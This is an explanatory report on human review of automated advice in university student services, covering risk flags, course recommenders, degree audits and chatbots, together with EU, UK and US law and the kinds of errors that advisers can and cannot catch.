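# Human review of automated advice in student services: when advisers should override it

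## What automated advice is and what human review of it can mean

Academic advising helps college and university students choose courses, meet degree requirements, and find money or support when things go wrong. An adviser is any member of staff who does this work, whether full time or alongside teaching. Colleges and universities rarely have enough advisers. *When AI Flags a Student in Trouble*, a July 2026 article in The EDU Ledger, reports that one adviser at a large public university in the United States may have four hundred students or more. About one in three American students who start a bachelor's degree do not finish it within six years.

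Colleges have bought or built software to do some of the work of advising. It picks out students who seem likely to fail, proposes courses, compares a student's record with the degree rules, and answers questions when offices are closed. Any output that tells a student or an adviser what the student should do, or which student needs help, counts as an automated recommendation. Human review means that a person examines the recommendation and has the power to change it. An adviser who cannot change a student's computer-made plan, or who can but never opens it, is not reviewing it.

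### Four kinds of recommendation

A risk flag is an alert that a student is likely to fail, disengage or leave. It might be triggered when a student stops logging in to the course website three weeks before final exams. Early-warning software produces these flags by combining logins with attendance, grades and financial-aid records to compute a risk score. When the score crosses a threshold, the system shows the student's name to an adviser. Georgia State University, the best-known American case, uses less data. Its system considers majors, credit hours, grades, academic progress and eligibility for aid, but not race, ethnicity, postcode, mental health or conduct on campus. It triggers more than a hundred thousand alerts a year. Each goes first to the student's own adviser, who chooses the response, from a meeting to a routine email. The EDU Ledger reports that some newer products message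 students directly, without going through an adviser first.

Systems that suggest courses or majors use a different calculation. *Skill-based Explanations for Serendipitous Course Recommendation* (Chau, Yu and colleagues, 2025) describes AskOski, a system at the University of California, Berkeley, that uses a student's major and the courses taken in each semester so far. The developers train its model on earlier students' histories to predict the courses in the latest semester from the rest of the history. For a current student, the model ranks about 20,000 courses, and the system keeps the top five from five different departments so that the list includes more than what similar students usually take. The list goes directly to the student without passing through an adviser.

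In that study, 53 undergraduates rated their interest in the suggested courses at about 2.8 on a scale from 1 to 5, slightly below neutral. It would be odd to call most of those suggestions errors, because the designers wanted courses that students would not expect, and no record shows whether a student should take one.

The degree-requirement check, which American colleges call a degree audit, involves no prediction. University of Iowa's *What is a Degree Audit?* explains that the registrar's office turns the rules in the university catalogue into code, and the software compares them with the student's courses. The rules that apply depend on when the student declared the major, so a student who declared in autumn 2025 keeps the 2025 requirements even if the department changes them a year later. Either the student or the adviser can run the audit, which produces a list of requirements met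 and outstanding within about 90 seconds. Michigan Tech's audit also shows a percentage, and 98% means that the student will have met every requirement once the current and registered courses are complete.

Because the rules are fixed, a wrong audit usually has an ordinary cause. For example, a student who passed chemistry at another college may still see it listed as an unmet requirement. Michigan Tech gives the likely reasons: nobody has entered or evaluated the transfer credit yet, the transferred course does not match the requirement closely enough, or a waiver has not reached the system.

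A language-model adviser is a chatbot that runs on a large language model, which is software trained on huge amounts of text to write replies to questions. The University of British Columbia (UBC) gives the example of a first-year student who misses an exam through illness and asks the university's tool what to do. The model receives the question, often with university documents that the software looks up and sometimes with the student's own record, and produces an answer in ordinary prose. The student normally reads the answer first, although some systems send a draft to an adviser instead.

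At Georgia State, staff write and vet each answer that the chatbot can send. A mistake in one of those answers is a staff mistake and can be corrected once for everybody. A language model writes a new answer each time, so nobody can check all its answers in advance.

Real products combine these kinds. *AI-Powered Academic Advisor Bolsters Course Planning at the SOE*, by Makarem, describes a tool on trial at the Lebanese American University that combines a course scheduler, a degree-progress check and an AI agent for policy questions. More than 250 engineering students have used it. *A Large Language Model-Based Academic Advising Assistant for Engineering Technology Students*, by Kuzlu, Jovanovic and Smith, presents a prototype from Old Dominion University in Virginia that is harder to review. The student enters completed courses and limits such as "no more than four courses per term", and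 a language model returns a plan for every remaining semester. The designers intend to add a separate rule checker that rejects plans that break prerequisites or credit limits, but they have not built it yet. The plan therefore looks like a degree check even though nearly all of it comes from the language model, and advisers should scrutinise it as they would a chatbot's answer. Advisers can read students' plans in the prototype, but that is not yet review by the definition above.

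### Errors, overrides and automation bias

A false positive occurs when the software flags a student who would have been fine. A false negative occurs when the software does not flag a student who needs help. The EDU Ledger points out that a sudden drop in attendance looks the same in the data whether the cause is flu, a mental health crisis or fear of a parent's arrest. If it was flu and the student is back in class the next week, the flag was a false positive. The reason for the absence is outside information, meaning a fact about the student that is relevant to the outcome but that the software does not have.

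The same pair of terms applies to a degree audit, where the two errors have very unequal consequences. Wrongly listing a requirement as outstanding may lead a student to take an unnecessary course, while wrongly listing it as met can delay their graduation.

An adviser overrides a recommendation by rejecting or changing it. With a risk flag, this means deciding that the flagged student is not at risk. Agreeing about the risk but emailing the student instead of telephoning is not an override, because the flag leaves the choice of response open.

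Overrides can also be wrong, as an invented example shows. Suppose a college has 1,000 first-year students, of whom 100 will fail the term without help. The software flags 150 students, 70 correctly and 80 wrongly, and misses the other 30 who need help. An adviser reviews the flags and overrides 40 of the wrong ones and 7 of the right ones. The catch rate, the share of wrong recommendations that reviewers override, is 40 out of 80, or 50%. The false override rate, the share of correct recommendations that they override, is 7 out of 70, or 10%.

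The list is now more accurate, with 63 of the remaining 103 flags right, compared with 70 of 150 before. But seven students in trouble have dropped off it. The 30 whom the software missed were never on it, so reading the flags more carefully will not find them. To find them, a college has to look at some students without flags, or listen to lecturers and the students themselves.

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without using evidence that it is wrong. An adviser shows this bias if they have a student's message about the flu but still record the student as at risk because the dashboard does. An adviser who had no such message lacked the information, which is a different problem with a different remedy. Reliable software can make the bias worse. *AdvisorX* (Jiang, Haroon and colleagues, 2025), a study of a chatbot that drafts answers for advisers, cites research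 on automation which found that people check a reliable system less carefully after monitoring it for a long time. A reviewer who has approved two hundred correct answers in a row is therefore less likely to notice a mistake in the next one.

### Four forms of review

In the strictest arrangement, a reviewer approves the output before the student sees it. AdvisorX works this way, and Georgia State's risk flags do too, in effect, because nothing reaches the student until an adviser acts. Approval can stop a wrong answer before it does harm, but it does nothing about a recommendation the software failed to make. It also delays correct answers along with wrong ones, and it fails whenever the reviewer approves without reading.

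Colleges often put the approval later, at the point where a decision takes effect. Michigan Tech lets students run an audit at any time, but an adviser must approve the completed audit before the university awards the degree. At Old Dominion, Kuzlu and colleagues report, the programme director reviews a student's whole record before the final semester and checks that the audit software reflects it, and the registrar's office checks again at graduation. These checks stop the university from awarding a degree in error, but they come too late for a student who chose the wrong course two years earlier because of a bad plan.

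An adviser who discusses a tool's suggestions with the student can learn things that they would miss by reviewing the suggestions alone. *Using AI to Make Academic Advising More Personal* (2026), an item from BYU-Idaho's own newsroom, describes how one adviser, Amy Staiger, asks the student's permission, shares the screen, and enters the student's interests and goals while they talk. The tool suggests careers, majors and courses, and Staiger then asks the student what it got wrong and what seems right. There may be no better test of a suggested major, since the student is the authority on what fits. Students are much less likely to catch a misread prerequisite, because they may not know the rule, so the adviser still has to look it up.

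Staiger uses the tool only in some appointments. A discussion requirement would go much further, because an adviser would have to talk through every automated recommendation with the student. The closest common practice is the advising block. At Old Dominion, students meet an adviser at least twice a year and cannot register for courses until the adviser lifts a block on their account after the meeting. The meeting covers the student's progress and plans as a whole but does not go through each output of each program.

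Under review of selected cases, some recommendations go to a person and the rest go straight to the student. When a rule sorts them by kind, this is called tiered review. Georgia State's chatbot answers routine questions about deadlines, but it forwards any message that mentions mental health to staff in the dean of students' office without replying itself. The University of Hawaiʻi applies the idea across its system of campuses, judging by the figures in Maui Now's *AI chatbots help UH students reach academic success before they ask* (2026). In the first quarter of 2026, about half of its students sent more than 100,000 messages to the university's chatbots. More than 1,900 questions were answered without direct staff involvement, and the system flagged 1,924 students for staff to follow up. The university estimates that this saved 165 hours of staff time. These figures show how the work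 is divided between staff and software, but without an error rate they don't show whether it is divided in the right place.

Selection protects the students whom the sorting rule picks out, but the rule can miss others who need help. A student who writes "I can't do this any more" under a question about dropping a course may need a person urgently. A filter that looks for the words "mental health" would produce another false negative here, because it would not send the message to a person.

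The least demanding form of human review is review at the student's request. Shippensburg University tells students on its *myDegreeAudit* page to contact their adviser if the audit appears incorrect. Jiang and colleagues mention a chatbot called ARGObot that emails an adviser to arrange an appointment when a student asks for a human. Before BruinBot launched at the University of California, Los Angeles, Brockenbrow (2025) reported in *BruinBot to launch accessible AI academic advising designed by students* that the student who designed the schedule planner intended students to make a schedule first and then take further questions to an adviser.

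Review on request catches mistakes that students can see, such as a missing transfer course, but misses those that look plausible. A student whose audit wrongly shows a requirement as met has no reason to complain, and that was the more expensive of the two audit errors. New students and those from homes where nobody has been to university are also the least likely to recognise a strange answer.

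### Where practice is heading

Some colleges want their software to reach students more directly. Bay (2026), in *5 Ways AI Is Reshaping Student Success*, reports that Austin Community College in Texas is rolling out the first version of a new early-warning platform this autumn, covering about 46,000 students. The Trellis Foundation, a Texas non-profit, is supporting the work with an $875,000 grant. The platform will combine records from across the college so that staff can connect students sooner with tutoring, financial aid, mental health services and help with basic needs. The chancellor, Russell Lowery-Hart, hopes to go further, and the college is trying to build a version that notifies students when a grade is entered and lets them book tutoring immediately.

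Sending automated advice without an adviser's review seems sensible for an offer of tutoring. A student who does not need tutoring can ignore the offer, and a week's wait for an adviser could do more harm than a few unnecessary messages. The case is much weaker for advice to drop a course or change a major, where a mistake may take a year to undo. But if every alert went through an adviser, fifteen-minute conversations about a hundred thousand alerts a year would take 25,000 hours.

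Anyone who sets up human review of automated advice therefore has to decide when an adviser should override the software's recommendation. They also have to decide whether advisers should review every recommendation, with a conversation each time, or only some of them, and if so which ones.

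## What laws and university policies require

The law only partly settles when advisers should review or override automated advice. In the European Union and the United Kingdom, whether a college must involve a person depends mainly on the effect on the student, so the rules are much stricter for refusing a scholarship than for suggesting an elective. American law requires less. Neither these laws nor the university policies that supplement them require advisers to discuss every automated recommendation with the student.

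### When a score counts as a decision in the EU

The EU's main privacy law, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), has applied since 2018 and covers universities. Article 22, reproduced in Eduverse's *Automated individual decision-making*, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal effects for them or affects them to a similar degree. Exceptions apply to decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law, or based on the person's explicit consent. When a university relies on a contract or consent, the student can still ask for a person to intervene, give their own view and contest the decision.

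A university that tries to avoid Article 22 by having a member of staff sign every letter is taking a risk, because of a ruling by the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU). The case, *OQ v Land Hessen* (CJEU, 2023), is usually called SCHUFA, after the German credit agency involved. SCHUFA calculated the probability that a person would repay a loan and passed it to lenders, who then granted or refused the loan. The court held that calculating the probability was already an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. According to the legal site Verfassungsblog (2023), the judges relied on the German court's account that too low a probability led to refusal in almost every case.

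Suppose a university scores applicants on their chance of passing a nursing programme, and a committee turns down almost everyone who scores below 40. Under the court's reasoning, the score itself probably counts as the decision, even though the committee signs off on it. This is an inference, since the court's case concerned lenders. But colleges can run a simple check by counting how often staff depart from a score that goes against the student.

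An ordinary risk flag is very different from this, because an adviser who calls every flagged student is only offering help, which the student can decline.

### Which advising tools the AI Act covers

The EU's 2024 AI Act regulates software according to the risk of its use, and Annex III lists the high-risk uses. Four uses in the current text, reproduced in Eduverse's *Classification of high-risk AI systems*, concern education: deciding admission or assigning people to institutions, evaluating learning outcomes, assessing the level of education that someone will receive or can access, and watching for prohibited behaviour during tests.

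High-risk software stays legal, but its makers and users take on extra duties. A maker can avoid these duties by showing that the software poses no significant risk, for instance because it performs only a narrow procedural task. This exemption doesn't apply to software that profiles people, which means using personal data to evaluate them or predict something about them, as a lot of advising software does. But a tool that profiles people is high-risk only if it also matches one of the four uses.

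The European Commission, the EU's executive, interprets the four uses with examples in its *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026). It also lists the examples on its *Education and vocational training* page. Six of them are close to the work of student services.

| Tool | High-risk in the draft? | The Commission's reason |
|---|---|---|
| Software that assigns students to particular courses or programmes | Yes | It directly affects the right to study |
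| Placement tool that recommends a beginner, intermediate or advanced class | Yes | A wrong placement can harm later prospects, even if staff can override it |
| Scholarship check based on income, expenses and family size | Yes | It determines access to the institution |
| Platform that tracks engagement and progress for teachers | No | It supports learning and generally makes no final decision |
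| Course suggestions based on interests and goals that students enter | No | Students use it to inform their own choices |
| Chatbot that gives general information about admissions | No | It gives no personalised advice that could influence an admissions decision |

The Commission doesn't mention early-warning systems by name. Its nearest example is the platform that tracks engagement, and a flag that leads only to a call from an adviser seems to belong in the same category. This no longer holds if the college uses the same score to decide who may move up to the next course, because it is then using the software to assess the level of education a student can reach.

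Course recommenders are harder to classify. In the Commission's example of a system that is not high-risk, students supply the information themselves and the institution does not use the system. A recommender like Berkeley's AskOski, which works inside the university from enrolment records, would not fit that example well if a European university adopted it. It probably still falls outside the high-risk class because it doesn't assign anyone to a course, but a buyer should ask the vendor to explain the classification in writing.

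A degree audit that only applies the registrar's rules probably does not count as AI under the Act. The Commission exempts even an AI-based grade calculator because it considers averaging marks a narrow procedural task.

Vendors can't avoid the rules by splitting a product into parts that look harmless on their own. If the parts together materially influence a decision about an individual, the Commission treats them as one system, which matters for packages that combine a scheduler, a degree check and a chatbot. Human involvement can help to show that a task is only preparatory, but a vendor can't classify a system as low-risk simply by requiring someone to look at the output. The Act requires an adviser's review for high-risk software as well.

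Colleges have until 2 December 2027 to prepare for the high-risk duties, which were originally due to begin on 2 August 2026. The EU postponed them in July 2026 through an amending law, the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). The timeline in the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025) briefing confirms the new date for education. For AI in regulated products, such as medical devices and toys, the duties begin on 2 August 2028.

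The classifications in the table could change before then. According to *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* by the Future of Privacy Forum, a think tank, the Commission has until August 2027 to publish its final guidelines. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) explains that the high-risk rules apply to a system already in use before the December 2027 date only if its design changes significantly afterwards. Systems meant for public authorities are treated separately, so public universities should check whether they count as public authorities.

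Since February 2025, the EU AI Act has banned emotion recognition in education, except for medical or safety reasons. A college's early-warning system therefore can't infer students' moods from their faces, even if advisers review the results.

### What the Act requires of reviewers and colleges

Most human oversight duties fall first on the company that supplies the software. The European Commission's *Article 14* requires the company to supply a high-risk system that the people overseeing it can understand the limits of, interpret and stop. These people must also be able to disregard, override or reverse its output in any particular situation. A placement screen with an "approve" button and no way to enter a different class would not meet this requirement.

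The same article explicitly requires suppliers to enable reviewers to stay aware of automation bias. Laux and Ruschemeier, in *Automation bias in the AI Act*, argue that this places too much responsibility on the supplier, because the design of the software and the setting where people use it also cause the bias. They also expect a duty of awareness to be hard to enforce. Their first point seems right for student services. A warning on the screen will do little for an adviser who has an hour to clear a long queue, and the supplier does not control that workload.

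The European Commission's *Article 26* requires a college to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. A graduate assistant with no power to change placement recommendations would not qualify. The college must also tell students when a high-risk system makes or helps make a decision about them, but a written notice is enough.

The Act gives people a right to an explanation, which is the closest it comes to requiring a discussion. Under the European Commission's *Article 86*, a person can ask what part the software played in a decision and what the decision's main elements were. The right applies only if the college based its decision on a high-risk system's output, the decision has legal or similarly significant effects, and the person considers that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. A student refused a scholarship might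 qualify, but one who merely dislikes a suggested major would not.

It is unclear whether students can use this right yet. The EU did not postpone Article 86, and the Act's general start date was 2 August 2026. But the rules that define a high-risk education system don't apply until December 2027, so the right may not cover any decisions until then.

A separate rule for chatbots has applied since 2 August 2026. The supplier must make sure that users know they are dealing with AI, unless that is obvious. Mondaq's *EU AI Act Transparency* notes an exception for tools that only assist a human who delivers the final answer. A European university could therefore use a tool like AdvisorX, which drafts replies for advisers, without a notice. A chatbot that answers students directly would need one.

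### The British test of meaningful involvement

The United Kingdom kept the GDPR when it left the EU, but the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22, which covers automated decisions, with four new articles that came into effect on 5 February 2026. Erskine-Fox, in *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*, describes the change as a move from a general ban with exceptions to permission with safeguards. Stricter conditions remain for sensitive data such as health records. An automated decision that draws on disability or counselling records, for example, needs the student's explicit consent or a legal ground linked to a substantial public interest.

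When an organisation makes a significant decision about people without meaningful human involvement, it must give them information about the decision, let them make representations, provide human intervention and let them contest the outcome. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), Britain's data protection regulator, lists these four safeguards in *Automated decision-making, including profiling* (2026).

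A college falls outside these provisions if a person properly makes the decision. The ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), where ADM stands for automated decision-making, explains what this requires. The reviewer must be involved before the decision takes effect and have the authority to change it. They also need enough training to understand the system's logic and limitations, and must understand the data and factors behind the result. The ICO expects this for every decision about a person, along with a record of how the reviewer was involved. It does not accept occasional spot checks, because the unchecked decisions have had no human involvement.

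In one of the ICO's examples, a clocking-in system flags an employee who is often late, and a manager reviews the data before deciding to issue a warning. The ICO accepts this as meaningful involvement. An adviser who reviews a student's attendance record before acting on a flag is in much the same position, but one who forwards every flag as a formal warning is not.

Much automated advice is not a significant decision. The ICO says that grading and personalised learning may have significant effects, but that a video service's suggestions usually don't. Suggesting an elective is more like suggesting a video, while steering a student away from the only route to a professional licence may be more like grading. The ICO also doubts that software makes a decision when it only applies a rule set by a person, such as which payment cards a shop accepts. The ordinary degree audit probably falls into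 this category.

Tiered review can be risky because the same decision may be trivial for one student and serious for another. A student dropped from a course for non-attendance might lose only a few credits, or might lose their visa. The ICO advises applying the safeguards to everyone unless the organisation can confidently tell which people a decision would seriously affect.

The ICO's guidance is still a draft, and the previous version will stay on its website until the consultation ends. A statutory code of practice is to follow. In a draft impact assessment in May, the ICO (2026) reported evidence that organisations implement meaningful human involvement inconsistently, which is one reason to set up a review carefully even where it formally meets the legal requirements.

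### A thinner set of rules in the United States

No federal law gives American students a general right to have a person review automated advice. The Education Department's letter of 22 July 2025 allows schools and colleges to spend federal grants on AI for purposes that include advising and identifying students who may need support, as long as they obey existing law. The department wants educators to lead the use of AI and the software to support advisers without replacing them. The letter sets no test for human review and includes no request that advisers discuss each output with the student.

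California's rule is more exact but applies more narrowly. Its privacy agency's regulations on automated decision-making took effect in January 2026, and businesses that already use the technology for significant decisions have until 1 January 2027 to comply. Significant decisions include admission to a programme, the award of credentials, suspension and expulsion. The regulations cover technology that replaces or substantially replaces human judgement. A person counts as involved in a decision only if they know how to interpret the output, analyse it along with other relevant information, and have the authority to change the decision.

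This test is close to the British one, but most colleges will not have to meet it. The underlying privacy act applies to for-profit businesses above certain thresholds, which excludes public universities and nearly all non-profit colleges. A large for-profit college could well be covered.

Colorado's AI Act, as passed in 2024, treated decisions about educational enrolment and opportunity as consequential and gave people a chance to appeal adverse decisions, with human review where technically feasible. In 2025 lawmakers delayed its start from February 2026 to 30 June 2026, and efforts to rewrite it continued after that. A college in Colorado should work from the current statute, because summaries from 2024 and 2025 may be out of date.

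### Two university policies compared

Because there is so little law on this subject, American universities write their own rules. Virginia Tech's *Responsible Use of AI in Advising*, last updated in February 2026, covers advisers' use of approved AI tools in general. The University of Utah's *Streamlining Advising with Zoom AI Companion* describes standards only for the summaries that software writes after online advising meetings.

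Virginia Tech and Utah both require advisers to check the software's work. At Virginia Tech, advisers must review any summary, draft or other output for accuracy, appropriateness and bias, and they remain fully responsible for their decisions and the support they give. At Utah, advisers must edit the summary and add anything missing before saving it as the official note. Both policies also require explicit consent before software transcribes a meeting, and Utah lets the student have the software switched off at any point.

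Virginia Tech recommends, but doesn't require, that advisers tell students when AI has helped to prepare materials or inform a recommendation. An adviser there could pass on a course plan that began as a chatbot's suggestion without mentioning the chatbot, provided they had checked the plan. Disclosure is hardly an issue at Utah, where the student has already agreed to the software.

Virginia Tech is much stricter about data and bars advisers from entering student records into any tool the university has not approved for use under FERPA, the federal law on the privacy of education records. Utah also wants its notes to comply with FERPA and planned training for advisers on consent and data privacy.

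Both policies assume that an adviser is already involved. Taken literally, Virginia Tech's principle that people initiate, guide and validate all AI-assisted work would rule out a chatbot that answers students when no adviser is available. But the policy is addressed to advisers and gives no rule for such a tool. Neither policy specifies when an adviser should override a risk flag or a suggested major.

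Neither requires advisers to discuss recommendations with students, and Old Dominion's advising block is still the closest practice to such a requirement. The European and British rights to present one's side don't require discussion of every recommendation either, because they cover only significant decisions and mostly depend on the student to use them. Since the law doesn't require these discussions, a college that wants them for every recommendation will have to justify the cost by the benefit to students.

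### Who answers for wrong advice

Virginia Tech states that advisers remain responsible, which sets an expectation for staff. This policy does not necessarily entitle a student who receives bad advice to compensation from the adviser or the university.

Students who sue over bad advice can find it hard to win. In *Hendricks v. Clemson University* (2003), a student had transferred to Clemson to play a final season of baseball. An adviser made a mistake about his courses, and he turned out to be ineligible to play. He sued for negligence, among other things, and lost, because the Supreme Court of South Carolina held that the university owed him no duty of care in advising him. In *Sain v. Cedar Rapids Community School District* (2001), however, the Supreme Court of Iowa allowed a claim to go ahead against a school district whose counsellor had wrongly assured a pupil that a course would count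 towards eligibility for college sport. The specific assurance in the Iowa case may partly explain the difference, but the answer depends mostly on the state.

The best-known chatbot case, *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, did not involve an adviser. The airline's chatbot told a customer that he could claim a bereavement discount after travelling, but the airline's policy did not allow this, and it refused to pay. In 2024, a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia rejected the airline's argument that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. The tribunal found that the airline had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate and ordered it to pay about 800 Canadian dollars in all. It also saw no reason why the customer should have checked the chatbot's answer against another page of the same website.

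The ruling binds no other court, and an airline's relationship with its customers differs from a university's with its students. Still, a university would be unwise to assume that it can deny responsibility for its chatbot's advice, or that telling students to confirm everything with an adviser will always protect it. If anyone has to compensate a student, it will most likely be the university, which may then try to recover the money from the vendor under their contract.

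Many students who have followed a wrong degree plan need a waiver, a substitute course or a free extra term, which the college can grant without a lawsuit. To do so fairly, the college has to know what the software recommended and whether an adviser approved it, so the record that the ICO asks for is worth keeping even where no law requires it.

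## The errors that review is meant to catch

Human review works well against some errors and hardly at all against others, because advisers can correct a mistake only if they can notice it. Some mistakes are visible on the screen, such as a course plan that includes a course missing from the catalogue. Others can be noticed only with information from the student. A bias against one group may show up only when someone counts a whole year of flags, and if the software never flags a student, the reviewer has nothing to examine.

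### Wrong, outdated and invented answers

Many wrong answers start with an old document. Reporters tested chatbots at Californian community colleges for The Markup's *California colleges spend millions on faulty AI systems* (2026). East Los Angeles College's chatbot gave the name of a president who had left the post the year before, and the wrong hours for the financial aid office. It drew on a library of questions and answers that staff review at least once or twice a year. Santa Monica College's chatbot, which reads the college's website, did better on most questions, but it still depends on staff keeping the pages current, since even a stronger language model would repeat an old date.

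An answer can also rely on a document that is up to date but meant for other students. At Korea University, the courses that a student needs depend on their department, year of admission and type of major. In *hoBIT*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) built 1,800 test questions around 60 student profiles and had two language models grade the answers from 0 to 1 for correctness and use of the right source. A standard system, which searched the university's documents without any information about the student, scored 0.29. Adding the student's profile to the question raised its score to 0.62, which closed nearly half of the gap to a perfect score. The researchers' own version, which asks the student for missing details before it answers, scored 0.63.

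An adviser can look for this error quickly. An answer about degree requirements that doesn't mention the programme or catalogue year probably needs checking, even if it reads well.

Citations help less than they seem to. *Carolina Guide* (Torkian and Zhou, 2026) describes a policy assistant at the University of South Carolina. Two people checked 20 answers it gave when no citation was required and found unsupported claims in two. They found none in another 20 it gave when it had to cite at least one source. With so few answers, the difference could easily be due to chance. The system also answered a question about the Aiken campus with material from the Columbia campus, and its automatic safeguard did not detect the error. A genuine citation to Columbia's policy would not have helped the student.

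An answer can stick closely to the right document and still be wrong or incomplete. *Unjamming Deferrals* (2026) tests a small language model on 43 questions about university policies, with answers apparently marked from 0 to 2. On exam deferrals, people gave its answers full marks for staying within the documents but only 1.37 for correctness. On scheduling, the correctness score was 0.73.

Language models also invent requirements and courses. *Domain-Grounded Evaluation of LLMs in International Student Knowledge* (Daitx and Amar, 2025), a study by the education company ApplyBoard, found that some models added plausible requirements to the ones in their reference documents. A student who asks what a study permit requires might be told to get a certificate they don't need, and spend weeks obtaining it. *SmartCourse* (2025) describes an automated course adviser that occasionally suggested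 courses outside the official list. A human adviser can catch an invented course by searching the catalogue, but catching an invented requirement takes longer because they have to read the whole rule to be sure it isn't there.

Degree plans give a model many more chances to go wrong, since one broken rule can spoil the whole plan. In *KnowPlan*, Cao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave a language model a complete, checked set of degree rules and asked it to plan for 1,000 combinations of programme and student. In 26.5% of cases, the plan broke at least one firm rule. Most prerequisites were in the right order, and the errors tended to involve credit limits, courses that can't be combined, and other policies. A conventional program that searches for plans satisfying every rule broke none.

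That program still needs the right rules. When the researchers gave it rules collected by a less thorough web crawler, it produced plans for 89.5% of requests, but only 88.1% of requests got a plan that satisfied the real rules. About 14 in every 1,000 requests therefore got an invalid plan that had passed the software's own check. Running the check again will give the same result, so advisers need to compare at least some plans with the catalogue itself.

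Most of these tests used small or older models, so their scores shouldn't be read as the error rate of a good product bought today. *AusClinBench* (2026) better shows what newer models can do, although it tests Australian clinical rules, not advising. In July 2026, ten models with live web search answered between 84% and 95% of its questions correctly, including questions for which the easiest answer to find online was outdated or foreign. These are high scores, but even a 5% error rate would mean 250 wrong answers a month in the college district that includes Fresno, which reports about 5,000 chatbot interactions a month. The true number might be lower, because many students ask easy questions.

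In the same benchmark's small test of 15 reworded questions, the models' answers stayed consistent between 67% and 93% of the time. An adviser who doubts an answer can ask the question again in different words. If the second answer differs, the adviser has good reason to look up the rule, but a match is only weak evidence that the answer is correct.

Automated advice about recent changes deserves particular suspicion. The College Investor, a consumer-finance site, found that Google's AI summaries generally answered basic financial questions correctly, but many of the wrong answers concerned changes to student loans and financial aid.

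Review can catch most of these errors if the adviser checks the answer against the rule and doesn't just judge whether it sounds right. The reviewer's expertise matters a great deal. A former financial aid employee, writing in New America's *FAFSA and Student Loan Help Is No Place for AI*, immediately saw that ChatGPT had given a wrong answer about Pell Grants, which are federal grants for low-income students. Most aid applicants would have had no reason to doubt the answer.

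The eight advisers who tried AdvisorX rated its answers 4.4 out of 5 for accuracy when a document answered the question directly. But Jiang and colleagues point out that the academics among them knew the detailed policies less well, so they may have missed some errors, and the ratings reflect how accurate the answers seemed. Some advisers also marked drafts as incorrect because they contained words such as "may", even though the system had told them separately what it was unsure about. When no document held the answer, the advisers preferred the system to decline, which seems wise because a refusal is much easier to review than a careful guess.

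### Missing and late records

Missing transfer credit can cause errors in a course planner's advice, just as it does in a degree audit. For *Discretion in the Loop*, Schechtman, Brandon and colleagues (2025) read notes that advisers at Georgia State wrote during a trial of intensive advising that began in 2016. Advisers often learned about credits earned elsewhere before those credits appeared in the university's data. Placement test results, which determine the level at which a student starts a subject, could also arrive late.

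Suppose a student passes the mathematics placement test on Friday and sees an adviser on Monday. The automated planner still recommends introductory algebra because its records don't yet include the result. The student could lose a term on a course they don't need, and that may delay every course that requires the next mathematics course.

Letting students enter their own records avoids the delay but creates other mistakes. In the Old Dominion prototype that Kuzlu and colleagues describe, a student who ticks a failed course as completed removes it from the plan. Some advisers who tried AdvisorX worried about similar mistakes in answers based on what students had told the system. Jiang and colleagues designed AdvisorX to show the date of any stored profile that a draft uses, so that the adviser can see whether the profile might be out of date.

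An incomplete record is one of the easier errors to catch, because the student usually knows what they have studied. An adviser should ask about other colleges, exams taken at school and recent tests, especially if the student has just transferred or a placement result is blank. They should also get the record corrected, because if they only change the plan, the software will probably make the same recommendation next term.

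### A prediction that fits the group but not the student

A risk score describes what happened to earlier students with similar records. If a good model gives a student a 30% chance of leaving, about 30 out of 100 students like them can be expected to leave, but the score doesn't show which ones. Two models can be equally accurate overall and still disagree about the same student.

Of 100 students with a 30% risk of leaving, about 70 should stay, so a prediction isn't wrong just because one of them stays. An error occurs when a college treats the score as certainty about what one student will do, or when an adviser ignores a fact that should change the score.

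The notes that Schechtman and colleagues read contain many such facts. One student had a health condition and needed classrooms close together. Another was staying with friends and relatives because the family had no permanent home. A third was at college mainly because of pressure from their father, but had promised to give the first year full effort. Each could have had the same grades, credits and financial-aid record as a classmate with none of these circumstances.

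Adding a few more fields to the database would not solve this. The reasons advisers gave for their actions varied widely, and many appeared only a few times. Students may also be unwilling, with good reason, to have their housing or family problems stored in a risk system.

An adviser can catch this kind of error only with information from outside the dashboard, which might come from a conversation, an email from a lecturer or an old meeting note. The Georgia State notes can't show whether the software was wrong about these particular students, because the researchers did not have the risk scores from the trial. The notes do show that advisers used facts that administrative records don't usually contain, and it is plausible that many of those facts mattered.

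### Different error rates for different racial groups

A model can be reasonably accurate overall and still make different mistakes about different groups. Gándara, Anahideh and colleagues (2024), in *Inside the Black Box*, tested this with a national survey of Americans who were in tenth grade (about age 16) in 2002. They trained several kinds of model to predict which of those who attended a four-year college would earn a bachelor's degree within eight years of their expected high school graduation. The models used common predictors such as school grades, family circumstances and demographic details.

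Gándara and colleagues found that the models wrongly predicted failure more often for Black and Hispanic students than for others. *Algorithmic Bias Continues to Impact Minoritized Students*, in Diverse: Issues In Higher Education, gives the rates as 19% for Black students and 21% for Latino students. By the study's definition, these are percentages of the students who earned a degree.

The models made the opposite mistake more often for white and Asian students. Gaskell reports in *Racial Biases Persist In AI-Based College Admission Tools* that, among students who did not earn a degree, the models wrongly predicted success for 65% of white and 73% of Asian students, compared with 33% of Black and 28% of Hispanic students.

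Which mistake does more harm depends on how the college uses the prediction, which a single figure for "bias" would not show. If a flag brings only an offer of tutoring, the white and Asian students whom the model overlooks lose the most, because nobody offers them help. If the college uses the same score to ration places or discourage students from difficult courses, the harm falls on Black and Hispanic students who would have succeeded.

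The researchers also tried several standard techniques for making predictions fairer. Some reduced the gaps, but none removed them. Leaving race out of the model is not enough either. Gándara and colleagues cite a 2021 study at a large American research university in which the gaps largely persisted whether or not the model included race and similar characteristics. This makes sense because other data, such as family income and the school a student attended, can carry much of the same information.

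These error rates don't come from a product that colleges can buy. The students started college about twenty years ago, and the models had no data on attendance or current grades. But the study is good evidence that overall accuracy isn't a sufficient test.

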